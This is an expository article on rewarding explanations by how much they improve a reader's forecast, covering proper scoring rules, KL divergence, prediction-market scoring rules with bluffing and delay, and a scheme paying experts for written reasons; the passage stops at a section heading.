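# Rewarding explanations by how much they improve predictions

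## How a scoring rule can pay for an explanation

Predictive gain measures how much an explanation helps its reader to predict something. To pay for explanations this way, someone asks the reader for a forecast before and after reading, waits for the outcome, and pays the writer according to how much the forecast improved. The method grew out of the scoring of weather forecasts in the mid-twentieth century. Economists later built versions of it into prediction markets and schemes for questioning experts, and AI researchers now use related rewards to train language models. The method is appealing because checking a forecast against an outcome is easy, while judging the explanation itself is often hard. But a reader's forecast can improve for reasons that have little to do with whether the explanation is truthful or complete, and paying for the improvement gives the writer an incentive to look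 for them.

Suppose a buyer hires a mechanic to inspect a used car. The mechanic writes her a short note, and after reading it she estimates how likely the car is to break down within a year. The mechanic is the explainer, the buyer is the receiver, and whether the car breaks down is the target. To base the mechanic's pay on the buyer's forecast, we first need a way to score forecasts.

### Marking a forecast

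A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Some rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster is paid, in dollars, the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes that a breakdown has probability 0.7 and announces r, she expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This grows with r, so she announces 1 instead of 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject this linear score for the same reason, despite its intuitive appeal.

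Meteorologists had faced this problem long before. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than to predict the weather. His remedy is now called the Brier score. For each occasion, it adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability of each category and what happened (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the rest). The final score is the average over occasions, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave a 0.3 probability of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

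The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, a forecast of 0.8 scores −0.22 if the event occurs and −1.61 if it does not. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score by stating her true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The log score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Let p(y) be the forecaster's real probability for outcome y and q(y) the probability she announces. Compared with honesty, announcing q changes her expected score by

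Σ p(y) log q(y) − Σ p(y) log p(y) = Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)].

For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. The sum is therefore at most Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is at most zero. Equality requires q = p, so any other announcement has a lower expected score.

The size of that loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of q from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

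The KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is zero when the forecasts p and q agree and positive otherwise. It serves as a distance between forecasts, although KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ. The corresponding measure for the Brier score is the sum of squared differences between p and q.

Several people contributed to these results. In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border credits the statistician I. J. Good with the proof for the log score, in a 1952 paper, and admits to finding Brier's own argument hard to follow. In 1956 the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy stated, without proof, the general form that every strictly proper rule must take. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) identifies L. J. Savage's 1971 paper as the point where such rules became a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

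In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman for advice. The payment had to encourage the weatherman to reveal his actual probabilities and to run whatever experiments his employer would have run at the same cost. McCarthy's solution amounted to selling the weatherman the business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. Anyone who pays for explanations also has to encourage both honesty and investigation, since a mechanic, for example, has to inspect a car before he can explain what is wrong with it.

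### Paying for somebody else's forecast

To pay the mechanic, the payer records the buyer's forecast q₀ before she reads the note. The mechanic writes a message m. The buyer reads it and gives a new forecast, q(y | m). When the year is over and the outcome y is known, the mechanic receives the predictive gain

log q(y | m) − log q₀(y).

Subtracting the buyer's starting score doesn't distort the mechanic's incentives, because the mechanic's explanation can't change that score. Other ways of adjusting for a baseline can distort them. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement by the largest improvement possible, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

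The gain can also be measured in money. For any decision with known payoffs, a forecast can be scored by what the decision-maker earns from taking the best action under that forecast. As Wu explains in *Trustworthy AI* (2025), this always gives a proper scoring rule. If the decision is the buyer's choice between buying and walking away, the predictive gain is how much better off the note left her.

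In 1960 Good proposed nearly the same formula in the philosophy of science. He measured the power of a hypothesis H to explain evidence E by log [P(E|H)/P(E)], the amount by which assuming H makes E less surprising. This is predictive gain if H is the message and P is the receiver's probability. The measure ignores whether H is likely to be true, so a conspiracy theory built to entail the evidence gets the highest possible score, and adding an irrelevant claim to H doesn't lower the score. In 1968 Good therefore distinguished this weak explanatory power from a strong kind, which adds γ log P(H), with γ between 0 and 1, to penalize improbable hypotheses. Predictive gain has no such penalty, so only the receiver's disbelief limits the score of an unlikely claim.

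What, then, should a mechanic write if he wants the money? Let p be his own belief about the target. His expected gain from message m is

Σ p(y) [log q(y | m) − log q₀(y)] = KL(p‖q₀) − KL(p‖q(· | m)),

as one can check by adding and subtracting log p(y) inside the bracket. The distance from his belief to the buyer's starting forecast is out of his hands. All he can affect is the distance from his belief to her forecast after reading, and he does best with the message that makes this smallest. His words enter the formula only through the forecast they produce. Whether they are true does not enter it at all.

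Suppose the buyer's probability starts at 0.5 and the mechanic's is 0.7. He has noticed that the timing belt is the original one, which is a bad sign, but the buyer has heard stories about timing belts and would overreact, moving to 0.9. He could instead invent a test drive and write that the gearbox slipped, which would move her to 0.7. The true remark has an expected gain of 0.7 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.1/0.5), about −0.07 nats, and the false one has an expected gain of 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5), about +0.08 nats. Saying nothing gains zero, so the mechanic prefers the lie to silence and silence to the true remark.

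| The mechanic's note | Buyer's forecast of a breakdown | Expected gain, log score (nats) | Expected improvement, Brier score | Expected gain, linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True: the belt is original | 0.9 | −0.07 | 0 | +0.16 |
| False: the gearbox slipped | 0.7 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| True: the belt is original but shows little wear | 0.7 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

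Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. Under the Brier score the bare truth earns nothing, because 0.9 and 0.5 are equally far from 0.7, and the lie still earns more. The linear score favours the bare truth, but only because it favours exaggeration in general. The last row shows that if the mechanic can find a true qualification that brings the buyer back to 0.7, honesty earns as much as lying. It earns no more, however, and the qualification may be harder to find than the lie about the gearbox was to invent.

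Linguists use the same reward to model cooperative speakers. Égré and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, assume a speaker who picks the message that brings the listener's forecast closest to her own in KL divergence. In their example, a number lies somewhere from 0 to 8, and the listener starts out treating all nine values as equally likely. The speaker has ruled out 0 and 8 and gives 96% probability to the values 3 to 5. "Between 1 and 7" states exactly what she has ruled out, but leaves the listener's forecast at a divergence of 0.89 nats from hers. "Around 4" rules nothing out, but it reduces the divergence to 0.65 because it puts more weight on the middle values. The predictive gain is therefore about 0.49 nats for the vague message and 0.25 for the exact one. Both messages are true, but with only these two to choose from, the speaker leaves out that 0 and 8 are impossible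 because conveying that the middle values are more likely improves the listener's forecast more.

Égré and colleagues also find that the formula gives some protection against falsehood. If the speaker thinks a value is possible and her message leads the listener to give it probability zero, the divergence, and therefore her loss, is infinite. This applies when she flatly denies something she thinks possible and the listener takes her literally. It doesn't help in the gearbox case, because the buyer moves from 0.5 to 0.7 without ruling anything out.

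By contrast, an explainer who already knows the outcome cannot overshoot. In the model of conversation in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021), the speaker knows the state of the world, and the value of an utterance is the log probability that a literal listener then gives to that state, so a higher probability is always better. A mechanic who somehow knew that the car would fail would prefer the remark that raises the buyer's probability of failure to 0.9, which gains 0.59 nats, over the lie, which gains 0.34. But he would prefer a wilder lie that raised it to 0.99 over both.

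### Where the average gain comes from

So far the mechanic has been choosing words for one car by his own lights. Over many cars the gain depends on how his notes and the breakdowns really go together. Let P be these actual frequencies, given the mechanic's habits of writing. For any single car the gain splits as

log [q(y | m)/q₀(y)] = log [P(y | m)/P(y)] − log [P(y | m)/q(y | m)] + log [P(y)/q₀(y)],

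and averaging over cars gives

average gain = I(M;Y) − reading error + starting error.

I(M;Y) is the mutual information between message and target, the average of log [P(y | m)/P(y)]. It is zero when the notes are unrelated to the breakdowns, and it grows as the notes better distinguish cars that break down from cars that don't. The reading error is the average KL divergence of the buyer's forecast after reading a note from the actual breakdown frequency among cars with that note. The starting error is the KL divergence of her forecast before reading from the overall breakdown rate.

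When the receiver's forecasts are correct both before and after the message, the two errors are zero and only the mutual information remains. Kong and Schoenebeck prove this in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). Their version accounts for what the receiver already knows, so a message that repeats it earns nothing. Multiplying the log score by b dollars sets the price of information about the target at b dollars per nat. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* makes this point about the rule behind some prediction markets.

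Suppose half of all cars have an original timing belt and break down with probability 0.7, while the other half have a new one and break down with probability 0.3. Buyers start at 0.5, which is right on average, so the starting error is zero. Truthful notes about the belts move buyers to 0.9 or 0.1. The notes carry 0.08 nats of mutual information, but the reading error is 0.15, so the mechanic loses 0.07 per car. Now suppose he instead writes "the gearbox slips" for every car with an old belt and "the gearbox runs smoothly" for every car with a new one, without driving any of them. If buyers respond with 0.7 and 0.3, the reading error is zero and he earns 0.08 per car. The mutual information is the same because the invented notes divide the cars into the same two groups as the truthful ones, so the difference in pay comes entirely from how buyers interpret the notes.

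An explainer can also earn a reward just by correcting an error in people's starting forecasts. Suppose one car in five breaks down within a year, but buyers start with a forecast of 0.5. A mechanic who tells every buyer this rate moves them all to 0.2 and earns 0.19 nats per car. His message has no mutual information with the target because it never varies. The buyers have learned something useful, but a made-up anecdote that lowered their forecasts by the same amount would earn the same reward. If the mechanic can choose which buyers to advise, or can frighten them before anyone records their first forecasts, he can increase the starting error and so his reward.

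Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract from a message, but real readers extract less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines a counterpart for limited readers as the amount by which the message improves the best log score achievable with the predictive models a reader can use. Under this definition, processing a message can add usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decryption, which adds nothing to what an unlimited reader could know but greatly increases what an ordinary reader can use. Much of honest explaining is this kind of processing, since the buyer may have the full diagnostic printout but be unable to make sense of it.

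Xu and colleagues assume a reader who is free to ignore the message, so usable information is never negative on average. The buyer at 0.9 would have done better by ignoring the remark about the belt, but didn't ignore it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that even a well-chosen model can score worse on a single case by using the message. An honest mechanic who brings the buyer to 0.7 loses 0.51 nats if the car happens to run all year, so he can be judged well only by his average over many cars.

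### When the receiver knows what the messages mean

Suppose now that the buyer has long experience of this mechanic and reads every note correctly, so that q(y | m) equals P(y | m) and there is no reading error. Then sending more information never lowers the expected gain.

Let x be everything the mechanic has found, and let m be a shortened or blurred version of it. A buyer who sees x forecasts the right probabilities for that car, P(y | x), while a buyer who sees only m forecasts P(y | m). By the definition of a proper scoring rule, no forecast has a higher expected score than the right probabilities, so the buyer who sees x expects to score at least as well as the one who sees only m. This holds for every x, and so on average. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove it for the gain under any proper scoring rule. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues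 (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, add that under a strictly proper rule, blurring lowers the expected score whenever it changes the buyer's beliefs.

Suppose a compression test splits the cars with a probability of 0.7 into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. A note about the belt alone earns 0.08 nats on these cars, while a note that also gives the test result earns 0.18 on average. It earns more because the best expected score is a convex function of the belief, a property that Gneiting and Raftery show to be equivalent to properness, so splitting one belief into two raises the average. The mechanic also has no motive to report only the alarming results. If he leaves out a reassuring result, the buyer stays at 0.7 while he believes 0.5, and he expects to lose 0.09 nats, compared with zero if he reports it.

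"Never lowers" is a weak guarantee. The rule neither rewards nor penalises a fact with no bearing on breakdowns, such as the colour of the seats, so it doesn't discourage padding. A complete explanation here is one that includes everything relevant to the target. The guarantee also depends on the reader. If a buyer stops following after three lines, a longer note may add more reading error than information.

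The result concerns completeness, not honesty. An explainer is honest if it states only what it believes to be true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it knows that bears on the target. The speaker who says "around 4" is honest but incomplete. The mechanic with the imaginary gearbox is dishonest but complete, at least if the belt is all he knows about. Once buyers have learned that "slipping gearbox" goes with a 0.7 chance of failure, they can learn everything he knows about their chances from his false notes. Mutual information stays the same under any consistent relabelling of the messages, so a payment that tracks it rewards a code as much as plain speech. Plain speech has an advantage when the reader takes words in their ordinary sense and draws the right conclusion from them.

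Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible when honest reporting is a best choice, but the term covers guarantees of very different strength. Honesty is a dominant strategy if it is best whatever anyone else does. It is an equilibrium if nobody gains by being dishonest when everyone else is honest, and Border uses the term in this weaker sense. Honesty is dominant for a forecaster who states her own probabilities under a strictly proper rule, because her score doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

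An explainer's score depends on how the reader interprets the explanation. If the mechanic plainly writes down all he knows and the buyer, trusting him, adopts exactly his belief p, then KL(p‖q(· | m)) is zero and the mechanic's expected gain is KL(p‖q₀), the most any note could earn. Honest and complete explanation is therefore an equilibrium, but it is not a dominant strategy, as the example of the buyer who jumps to 0.9 showed. Kong and Schoenebeck do guarantee dominance for peer prediction, which pays people for answers that nobody can check. There the payer computes the mutual information directly from an unlimited run of reports, so no reader can misinterpret them. Even then, consistently relabelling the honest answers earns as much as giving them unchanged.

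There are other equilibria besides the honest one. The mechanic and buyer might swap the meanings of "sound" and "doubtful", and neither could gain by switching back alone. Or the buyer might ignore every note. The mechanic then earns zero whatever he writes, so he may as well write nonsense, and a buyer who expects nonsense is right to ignore it.

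## Paying traders for improving a market's forecast

A prediction market can pay traders for improving a forecast without anyone having to interpret a note. The market displays a public forecast, and each trader may replace it with a new one. The mechanic would enter 0.7 himself, rather than write a note that a reader might overreact to by forecasting 0.9. But other traders still draw conclusions from what he enters, and if he can trade again later, he may profit from misleading them or from withholding what he knows until then.

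### Sharing one scoring rule

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, wanted to fix a weakness in each of two existing methods. Scoring rules work well with a single forecaster, but several forecasters leave the sponsor with several conflicting forecasts. Ordinary betting markets merge opinions into one price, but every bet needs someone to take the other side. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they don't, nobody will bet with him. Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, lets traders take turns using the same scoring rule. A trader who changes the forecast from r to q receives the score of q minus the score of r. Under the log score, if the outcome turns out to be y, that payment is

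b log [q(y)/r(y)],

where the sponsor chooses b to set the size of the stakes.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a product will launch on time. It opens the market at 0.5 and sets b at $100. Ann raises the forecast to 0.7, Ben lowers it to 0.6, Carla raises it to 0.9, and the product launches on time. Ann receives 100 log(0.7/0.5), or $33.65. Ben made the forecast worse and owes $15.42, and Carla receives $40.55. The company pays $58.78 in all, which is exactly 100 log(0.9/0.5). Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel and the payments telescope:

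Σ [s(rₜ) − s(rₜ₋₁)] = s(r_last) − s(r_opening).

The company's bill therefore depends only on the opening and final forecasts, however many people trade in between. Here it can't exceed 100 log 2, or $69.31. With n possible outcomes and an even opening forecast, the limit is b log n. Since traders like Ben can lose money, Hanson requires a deposit large enough to cover their largest possible loss.

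A trader who acts only once does best by entering her true belief p, because the log score is strictly proper and she can't change the forecast r that she found. Her expected payment is b times KL(p‖r), so she expects to profit whenever p differs from r. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) reports that specialist firms ran markets using this rule for Ford, Chevron, Best Buy and General Electric.

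Hanson acknowledges in a note that his argument for honesty leaves out how a trader's report may influence later reports, and so change what she can earn by trading again.

### When a trader can come back

In the simplest case, Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob has only one turn, so he enters his true belief. Alice does the same on her last turn, since she can no longer gain by misleading anyone. If she can work out what Bob knows from his forecast, the final forecast reflects everything the two of them know, whatever her first trade was, so their total reward is fixed. As *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) points out, Alice's best first trade is therefore the one that leaves Bob with the smallest reward.

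Whether that move is honest depends on how their information is related. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, studied two possibilities, assuming risk-neutral traders who all know how the signals and the outcome are jointly distributed. (A signal is whatever a trader has privately observed.)

Signals are conditionally independent if they are unrelated once the outcome is known. Suppose the question is whether a batch of products contains good or bad materials, and several customers have each seen whether their own item broke in the first month. The breakages are related only through the quality of the materials. Chen and colleagues show that, when signals are conditionally independent, Bob's expected profit equals the uncertainty about his signal after Alice's move, minus a term that she can't affect. So Alice wants her forecast to reveal as much as possible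 about Bob's signal, and her honest forecast reveals the most. Honest trading at the first opportunity is an equilibrium, and it is the only one if every signal changes a trader's belief and different signals lead to different beliefs.

Signals are independent if they are unrelated before anyone knows the outcome, as when each voter knows only their own vote and the question is who wins. Alice's vote reveals nothing about Bob's, but it helps him judge what his own vote means for the result. Anything she discloses therefore raises his profit, so her best first move is not to trade. Chen and colleagues prove that trading honestly right away isn't an equilibrium with independent signals if each signal always matters, whatever the others are. Even if traders have unlimited turns, no equilibrium reveals all their information after a finite number of trades.

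Chen and colleagues also give an example of bluffing. Alice and Bob each see one coin, and the market forecasts whether both came up heads. With fair coins, the forecast opens at 0.25. An honest Alice moves it to 0.5 if she has heads and to 0 if she has tails. If Bob trusts her and also has heads, he will then move it from 0.5 to 1. This gives Alice a reason to bluff when she has tails. She can enter 0.5, wait for Bob to move the forecast to 1, and then correct it to 0. Under the log score, her reward for this correction is unlimited. The money comes from Bob, since the sponsor's total loss is bounded.

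Bob can anticipate this. Chen and colleagues restrict Alice to two openings, being honest or acting as if she had heads, and find an equilibrium in which she mixes them. For fair coins, she chooses honesty two-thirds of the time. Because she may be bluffing, Bob raises the forecast only to 0.75 when he has heads. When Alice has tails, bluffing first loses her 0.41 nats. Half the time Bob has heads, and she then earns 1.39 nats by correcting the forecast. Bluffing therefore earns her 0.29 nats on average, the same as she would earn by honestly moving the forecast to 0.

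Alice lies in this equilibrium and averages 0.29 nats over all coin flips, compared with 0.22 if she were always honest and Bob trusted her. She would average even more, 0.35, if she could pass her first turn and Bob expected her to.

### Waiting and hurrying

Traders have the strongest reason to wait when each fact is useless without the other. Suppose the market forecasts whether two fair coins, one seen by Alice and one by Bob, landed on different sides (the exclusive-or of the coins). The forecast starts at 0.5, and seeing only one coin doesn't change it.

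Suppose each trader announces their coin's result along with a forecast. If Alice goes first and says "heads", the forecast stays at 0.5 and she earns nothing. Bob then compares her coin with his, moves the forecast to certainty and earns log 2, about 0.69 nats. If Bob goes first, Alice earns that amount instead. Each would therefore rather the other went first, and if neither announces before the market closes, the sponsor learns nothing.

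If traders could enter only probabilities and not announce their coins, Alice would enter 0.5 whichever side she saw. Bob would learn nothing and enter 0.5 too, and the two would agree forever without finding the answer. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses this example to show that people can agree without having combined what they know. The failure depends on the coins being perfectly fair. If each lands heads 51% of the time, Alice enters 0.49 after heads and 0.51 after tails, so her forecast reveals her coin. She earns about 0.0002 nats, and Bob still earns nearly 0.69.

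Now suppose Alice and Bob have both seen how the same coin landed, and the market is forecasting the result. Whoever trades first moves the forecast from 0.5 to certainty and earns 0.69 nats. The other can't improve the forecast any further and earns zero, so both have a reason to trade quickly.

Many cases lie between these two. The table shows what honest traders earn on average when each has one turn and their announcements reveal their signals.

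| What the market forecasts and what each trader knows | First to speak (nats) | Second to speak (nats) | Better to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two coins differ; each trader sees one | 0 | 0.69 | Wait |
| Whether two coins are both heads; each trader sees one | 0.22 | 0.35 | Wait |
| A yes-or-no fact; each trader has a separate test that is right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.13 | Hurry |
| How one coin landed; both traders see it | 0.69 | 0 | Hurry |

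*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) turns this pattern into a general theory. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already knows the others, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are roughly substitutes. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture condenses) are complements, because rain depends mainly on how close together they are.

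Chen and Waggoner prove that traders in a market reveal everything as soon as possible in every equilibrium if their signals are substitutes, and hold everything back as long as possible if the signals are complements. The theorems use strict definitions of both terms, under which the comparison must also hold when a trader has released only part of a signal or a blurred version of it. They also require that different signals produce different forecasts, which rules out the fair exclusive-or market if traders enter only probabilities. The converses are true as well. For example, if signals fail the strict test for substitutes, immediate disclosure is unprofitable for at least one trader under some order of trading.

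These results limit what predictive gain can do for completeness. Under the log score, a correctly read message still earns on average its mutual information with the outcome, given what is already public. For Alice's and Bob's signals A and B and the outcome Y, the total splits as

I(A,B;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y | A).

The total is the same if it is split with B first, but the shares can be very different. A trader is paid for how much a fact improves the forecast when they disclose it, and nothing for making later facts useful. Alice's coin is worth 0 if disclosed before Bob's and log 2 if disclosed after it, although both coins are equally necessary to the answer.

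An explainer who held both coins would have no reason to wait. He would earn log 2 whether he announced them together or one after the other, as long as nobody else traded in between. Alice and Bob wait because each knows only half the answer, and whoever completes it gets the whole reward.

### Revealing just enough

If Alice can trade before and after Bob, neither full disclosure nor silence is always best. If she stays silent in the exclusive-or market, Bob has no reason to move the forecast from 0.5, so she learns nothing about his coin. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, avoid this by having Alice announce the result of her real coin with a small probability, and otherwise flip another coin and announce that result.

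Suppose Alice announces her real coin 10% of the time and a random flip otherwise. Her announcement is then correct 55% of the time, since the random flip is right half the time. Bob compares it with his own coin and moves the forecast to 0.55 or 0.45, for an average gain of 0.005 nats. Alice's announcement gave Bob little information, but the direction of his move tells her which side his coin shows. She then moves the forecast to certainty and gains the other 0.688 nats.

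Kong and Schoenebeck assume that Alice commits to this method in advance and that Bob knows it. They justify this by supposing that the market runs repeatedly, so others eventually learn her method. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) shows that the same description fits her equilibrium behaviour even if she neither commits to the method nor announces it.

Partial disclosure can also be best when Bob would have traded even if Alice had stayed silent. In another of Kong and Schoenebeck's examples, Alice has a single yes-or-no signal. Her best strategy is to send one message every time she sees one value and 18% of the time she sees the other, and to send a second message the rest of the time. Bob can then be certain of her signal only when he receives the second message.

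### Whether the market gets there in the end

Hanson replied to the problem of strategic reporting that the market's forecast should eventually stop changing. Once nobody expects further changes, the final forecast should be what each trader would honestly report. Hanson (2007) makes a similar argument, but concedes that traders may be tempted to lie along the way. In the exclusive-or market, however, every trader can honestly report 0.5 even when their combined information is enough to determine the answer.

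Ostrovsky identifies when this can happen. A bet is non-separable if, for some starting probabilities, every trader would expect the same value whatever they had seen, even though the true value might be different. The exclusive-or bet is non-separable. All other bets are separable, including any bet that pays in exactly one possible state of the world, such as "both coins are heads", which pays in one of four states.

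Ostrovsky proves that for separable bets, the forecast converges to the value implied by everyone's combined information in every equilibrium, provided that trading continues for infinitely many rounds. The beliefs of an outsider who knew the traders' strategies and watched every trade would eventually settle. If they settled while she was still unsure of the bet's value, separability would guarantee that some trader could expect a worthwhile profit from correcting the forecast, and in equilibrium someone would take it. Bluffing and delay can therefore slow this convergence but not prevent it. Ostrovsky leaves open whether an equilibrium always exists under the ordinary, undiscounted rule.

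The later paper by Kong and Schoenebeck shows that when signals are conditionally independent, approximate agreement limits how much private information the forecast can be missing. If no trader's remaining private information is worth more than ε, then all of it together is worth at most ε times the number of traders. This bound fails in the exclusive-or market because the coins are not conditionally independent, and the two together are worth 0.69 even though each is worth nothing alone.

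Ostrovsky's guarantee also depends on how traders handle uncertainty. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that markets for separable bets can fail to combine traders' information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. An uninformed sponsor's choice of opening forecast can then affect how much information the market combines. Their prediction-market experiment supports both claims.

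### Remedies

Chen and colleagues propose discounting later trades by multiplying the payment for the i-th trade by δ^(i−1), with δ between 0 and 1. For two traders with independent signals, they prove that the gap between the market's forecast and the best possible one shrinks exponentially, although some bluffing may remain. The speed depends on the sum of what each trader would earn by going first, divided by the total available. This ratio is 0.77 for the both-heads bet and zero for the exclusive-or bet, which the proof excludes. In the exclusive-or bet, discounting makes waiting less profitable for Alice, but trading first still earns her nothing. Discounting also reduces payments to people who trade late only because they learned something late.

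A sponsor could instead give each trader a single turn, so that traders do best by reporting honestly when their turn comes. But if traders can choose when to take their turn, Chen and colleagues find that those with independent signals still prefer to go second. If the sponsor fixes the order, traders no longer have that choice, but their shares of the reward are still unequal. The first person in the exclusive-or market earns zero whatever she says about her coin, so she won't look at it if doing so takes any effort or money.

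Chen and Waggoner studied whether a better scoring rule could turn complements into substitutes, and their results were mostly negative. For some sets of signals no scoring rule does this, and no nontrivial signals are substitutes under every rule.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable bet non-separable. They let traders buy additional signals in every round. As the price of a signal falls, the market comes to combine traders' information successfully for nearly all bets, whatever the traders knew at the start. Their June 2025 draft keeps this remedy, which gives traders more information but does not pay Alice for the coin she already has.

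In *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu warn that traders competing to be first may waste the market's benefits. If two people spend money to learn the same fact, the sponsor gets it sooner but learns no more than either could have provided alone. Schoenebeck and colleagues therefore design markets that balance how quickly information arrives against what traders spend to obtain it.

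## Paying experts for their written reasons

Traders in a prediction market enter probabilities but earn nothing for the reasons behind them. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) designed a scheme that pays for both. Experts report one after another to a supervisor, who keeps a running forecast. Each expert earns the amount by which his report improves the supervisor's log score, much as a trader earns money for improving the market's forecast.

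Suppose the car buyer hires several mechanics and asks a friend to act as supervisor. Each mechanic reads all the earlier reports, gives his own probability of a breakdown, and may add his reasons. The friend then updates her forecast. Because each mechanic states a probability, she doesn't have to guess from his note how worried to be.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the mechanics' reasons add information to their stated probabilities, because experts often draw on the same evidence and their probabilities don't show how much of it they share.

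Evidence is easier to combine in log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Log odds are zero at a probability of 0.5. Suppose the friend starts at 0.5 and can tell from the mechanics' forecasts that the first has evidence worth 1.5 and the second has evidence worth 0.5. If they looked at different parts of the car, the total is 2, a probability of 0.88. But perhaps both saw the same worn belt, worth 1. The first also found low compression, worth 0.5, and the second found clean oil, worth −0.5. The total is then 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, a probability of 0.73. The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so the friend needs the mechanics' reasons to tell the cases apart.

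In the formal model, everyone starts with the same prior and knows how the evidence is distributed. Each expert's evidence, in log odds, follows a normal distribution with variance 2τ. Its mean is τ if the event will happen and −τ if it won't, so τ measures how much one expert knows. Any two experts share a fraction ρ of their evidence. An expert who gives reasons reveals exactly which pieces of evidence he holds.

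Without reasons, the best the reader can do is discount everyone equally. She adds up the evidence of t experts and divides by 1 + (t − 1)ρ, which shifts her log odds by an expected tτ/[1 + (t − 1)ρ] towards the truth. With ρ = 0.5 and τ = 1, two experts give a shift of 2/1.5, or 1.33. With reasons, she can count the shared half and the two private halves once each, for a shift of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The equal discount gives the shared evidence too much weight (4/3) and the private evidence too little (2/3). If she starts at a probability of 0.5, the two reports improve her log score by an average of 0.25 nats without reasons and 0.28 with them.

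The difference is small, but it can grow as more experts report. How much it grows depends on how the overlaps are arranged, as the table shows for ρ = 0.5 and τ = 1.

| Number of experts | Expected shift without reasons | With reasons, if each expert has half as much new evidence as the one before | With reasons, if all experts share the same half of their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
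| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.00 | No limit |

In the last column, the experts have all read the same file and each made one observation of their own. If the file is misleading, hearing from more experts doesn't help a reader who can't separate the file from the observations. If the experts give their reasons, she can count the file once and add each new observation. Reasons have no value in this model if ρ is 0, when the experts' knowledge doesn't overlap, or if ρ is 1, when they all know the same things.

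### Getting experts to write them

Let s₍ₜ₎(y) be the probability that the supervisor gives to the actual outcome y after the t-th report. The t-th expert receives

aₜ log [s₍ₜ₎(y)/s₍ₜ₋₁₎(y)],

where aₜ sets the stakes, and he pays a cost c if he writes out his reasons. The supervisor earns the log score of every forecast she makes along the way, minus the score of the prior.

Srinivasan and colleagues first show that the supervisor does best by stating her true forecast at every step, since a strictly proper rule scores each forecast separately. They then argue that if she trusts an honest expert, she should adopt his probability as her own, because he has read everything she has read and also has evidence of his own, while she has no evidence of her own.

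This removes the expert's motive to explain himself. If a mechanic enters 0.7, the friend will move to 0.7 whether or not he writes a note, so he doesn't write one. Yet if everyone wrote notes, her expected score would be higher from the second report onwards whenever ρ is strictly between 0 and 1. In the numerical case, the first mechanic's reasons would raise the expected score of her second forecast by 0.02 nats, but he gains nothing by giving them.

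The supervisor can solve this by committing in advance to ignore any report that comes without reasons. An expert who gives only a number then earns zero. If aₜ is larger than c divided by the expected improvement in her log score, writing out her reasons is worth the effort. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that it is then a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for every expert to report both belief and reasons truthfully, meaning that no expert can gain by being dishonest at any point in the sequence, given what she believes about the others.

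The stakes have to rise as the experts have less new evidence to add. Suppose it costs each mechanic $5 to write a note, and each has half as much new evidence as the one before. The first expects to improve the forecast by 0.20 nats, so his stakes must exceed $25 per nat. The second expects to add 0.07 nats and needs about $68 per nat, and the third needs more than $150.

### Strict for the belief, weak for the reasons

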